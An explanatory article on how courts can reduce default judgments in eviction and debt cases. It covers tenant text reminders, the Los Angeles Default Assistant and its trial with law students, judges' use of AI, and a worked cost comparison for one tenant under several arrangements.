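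Lack of information may explain up to 30 percent of default judgments, according to *Essays in Housing and Urban Economics* (Bi, 2025). Some of the improvement came from landlords withdrawing cases. Appearing in court cut a tenant's chance of eviction within 30 days from 96 percent to an estimated 34 percent, but did not change how much the tenant owed. The third group's texts also told tenants that those who appear owe less on average. Since appearing did not itself reduce the debt, a court that copies the texts should leave that claim out.

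Tenants who do respond still need to find help. The Los Angeles referral tool will use AI to ask about a person's situation and suggest suitable services. It could give wrong information, as an Arizona eviction chatbot sometimes did, or send people to offices that are already full. Reliable tools also take time to build. Alaska's court system expected to finish a chatbot in three months but needed more than a year, according to Butler, and still included a warning that the chatbot could make mistakes. The staff the court system trains to discuss AI drafts avoid endorsing any tool.

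### Error checks before default judgments

Temple Law School's *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (2023) reports that only about 1 percent of people with default judgments ask the court to reopen the case, so mistakes in these judgments usually go uncorrected. The Los Angeles tool, called the Default Assistant, checks debt buyers' papers against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, recommends a finding on whether the requirement is met, and links to the passage it relied on, but court staff make the decision.

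Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant in a randomized trial with law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students who used it were 26 percent faster and judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for those who worked alone, cutting errors by nearly half. Accuracy rose most on the date of the last payment, from 78 to 88 percent. Students with the assistant also caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 for those without it, but they wrongly rejected slightly more valid requests, so their overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed. Both groups missed half of the six cases in which the collector had not properly shown that it owned the debt. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, so students using a version built on a newer model might catch more.

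The court may have to choose between better review and less work. Its staff now spend about four minutes on each case, or 2,000 hours a year for 30,000 cases. The trained assistants who audited past cases took about 14 minutes per case, which would come to about 7,000 hours a year. A 26 percent saving would cut that to roughly 5,200 hours, still far more than staff spend now.

Debt collectors would bear most of the costs that fall outside the court, because they would have to correct or prove claims that now pass unchallenged. The check does not start an exchange of motions. Schwartz would also give plaintiffs' lawyers a tool to check their requests before filing. That could spare the court repeated reviews of the same case, though tidier paperwork would not show whether the debt was real.

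The check could fail in several ways. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on points that others had judged correctly without AI. Schwartz warns that an error in a court-wide tool would repeat far more consistently than one judge's mistake. Software also makes it harder for a court to change its review process when the law changes. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study inside the court, which should show whether staff keep checking the tool's work once the tool is no longer new.

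### Judges' own use of AI

Judges could use AI to get through longer filings, but they disagree about how much it should do. Schwartz wants AI to find figures, compare documents and flag problems, and judges to make the decisions. She wants every judge in a court to have the same tool, because the quality of review now depends partly on each judge's skill with a chatbot. Daniel Ho and Martin (2026) argue in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges' current options are unsatisfactory, and call for a secure system, run by the judiciary, where judges can test the most advanced models.

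The main objection concerns due process. A party must be able to challenge the reasons for a decision, and *How to Harness AI for Justice* points out that many AI systems cannot give the reasons for their output. Links to the evidence, like those in the Default Assistant, partly solve this problem for simple checks, but they help less when a judge has to decide which witness to believe.

Using AI to read filings would save the court's time but not necessarily the opponent's. A landlord would still have to answer a tenant's ten motions even if a judge could read summaries of them in minutes. A court that could handle long filings easily might also have less reason to limit them.

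### One tenant under three arrangements

Suppose a landlord sues a former tenant for $3,000 in unpaid rent. The landlord's ledger shows a $400 payment that the complaint leaves out. A judge would deduct another $600 because the heating failed all winter, so the tenant owes $2,000. The landlord's lawyer charges $300 an hour. All figures here and in the table are assumptions.

The tenant, using only a general chatbot, drafts an answer, sends two discovery requests that the chatbot offered to write, and files a motion when the landlord's responses seem incomplete. The landlord's lawyer spends one hour on the answer, three on the discovery requests, two on the motion and three at trial.

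In the second arrangement, the user answers a tool's questions about payments and repairs. The tool then ticks two defences on the standard answer form, adds a sentence of facts for each, and drafts a one-page offer to pay $2,000 in instalments. The lawyer spends an hour checking the ledger and another settling the case.

In the third, the tenant files nothing. A court-run tool compares the landlord's request for default judgment with the ledger, staff confirm the $400 error, and the landlord files a corrected request. The Default Assistant covers only debt suits so far, but Worledge and colleagues think a similar tool could check leases and rent ledgers.

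| Arrangement | Tenant's papers | Landlord's papers after the complaint | Landlord's legal fees | Court's work | Tenant must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | None | Default request | $300 | One review, 4 minutes | $3,000 |
| General chatbot only | Answer, two discovery requests, motion | Two responses, reply to motion | $2,700 | Motion and trial, 2 hours | $2,000 |
| Tool with standard answer | Answer, settlement offer | Settlement agreement | $600 | Filing and approval, 15 minutes | $2,000 |
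| Court-run error check only | None | Default request, corrected request | $450 | Two reviews, 10 minutes | $2,600 |

The general chatbot and the standard-answer tool both lead to the right amount, but the chatbot costs the landlord $2,100 more. Once the discovery requests arrive, the landlord would have to spend another $2,400 in fees to recover $2,000 and would do better to drop the suit, so the tenant might avoid paying a debt they owe. The chatbot could also produce the cheaper result if the tenant asked it only for an answer and an offer. The specialist tool would do no better than the court's check if it failed to ask about the heating.

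The landlord would also settle for less than $2,000. A trial takes three hours of the lawyer's time and a settlement takes one, so any offer above $1,400 is better for the landlord than a trial. A tool designed to help only the tenant might therefore propose $1,450. Both sides would still avoid a trial, but the tenant would pay $550 less than the amount owed.

The court's error check misses the heating because none of the landlord's papers mention it. But the check works for tenants who do nothing, and tenants file no answer in about 60 percent of Los Angeles eviction cases. Suppose 100 tenants were in this position, 40 used the standard-answer tool, and 60 filed nothing. Courts would order those 60 to pay a total of $60,000 too much without the error check, and $36,000 too much with it.
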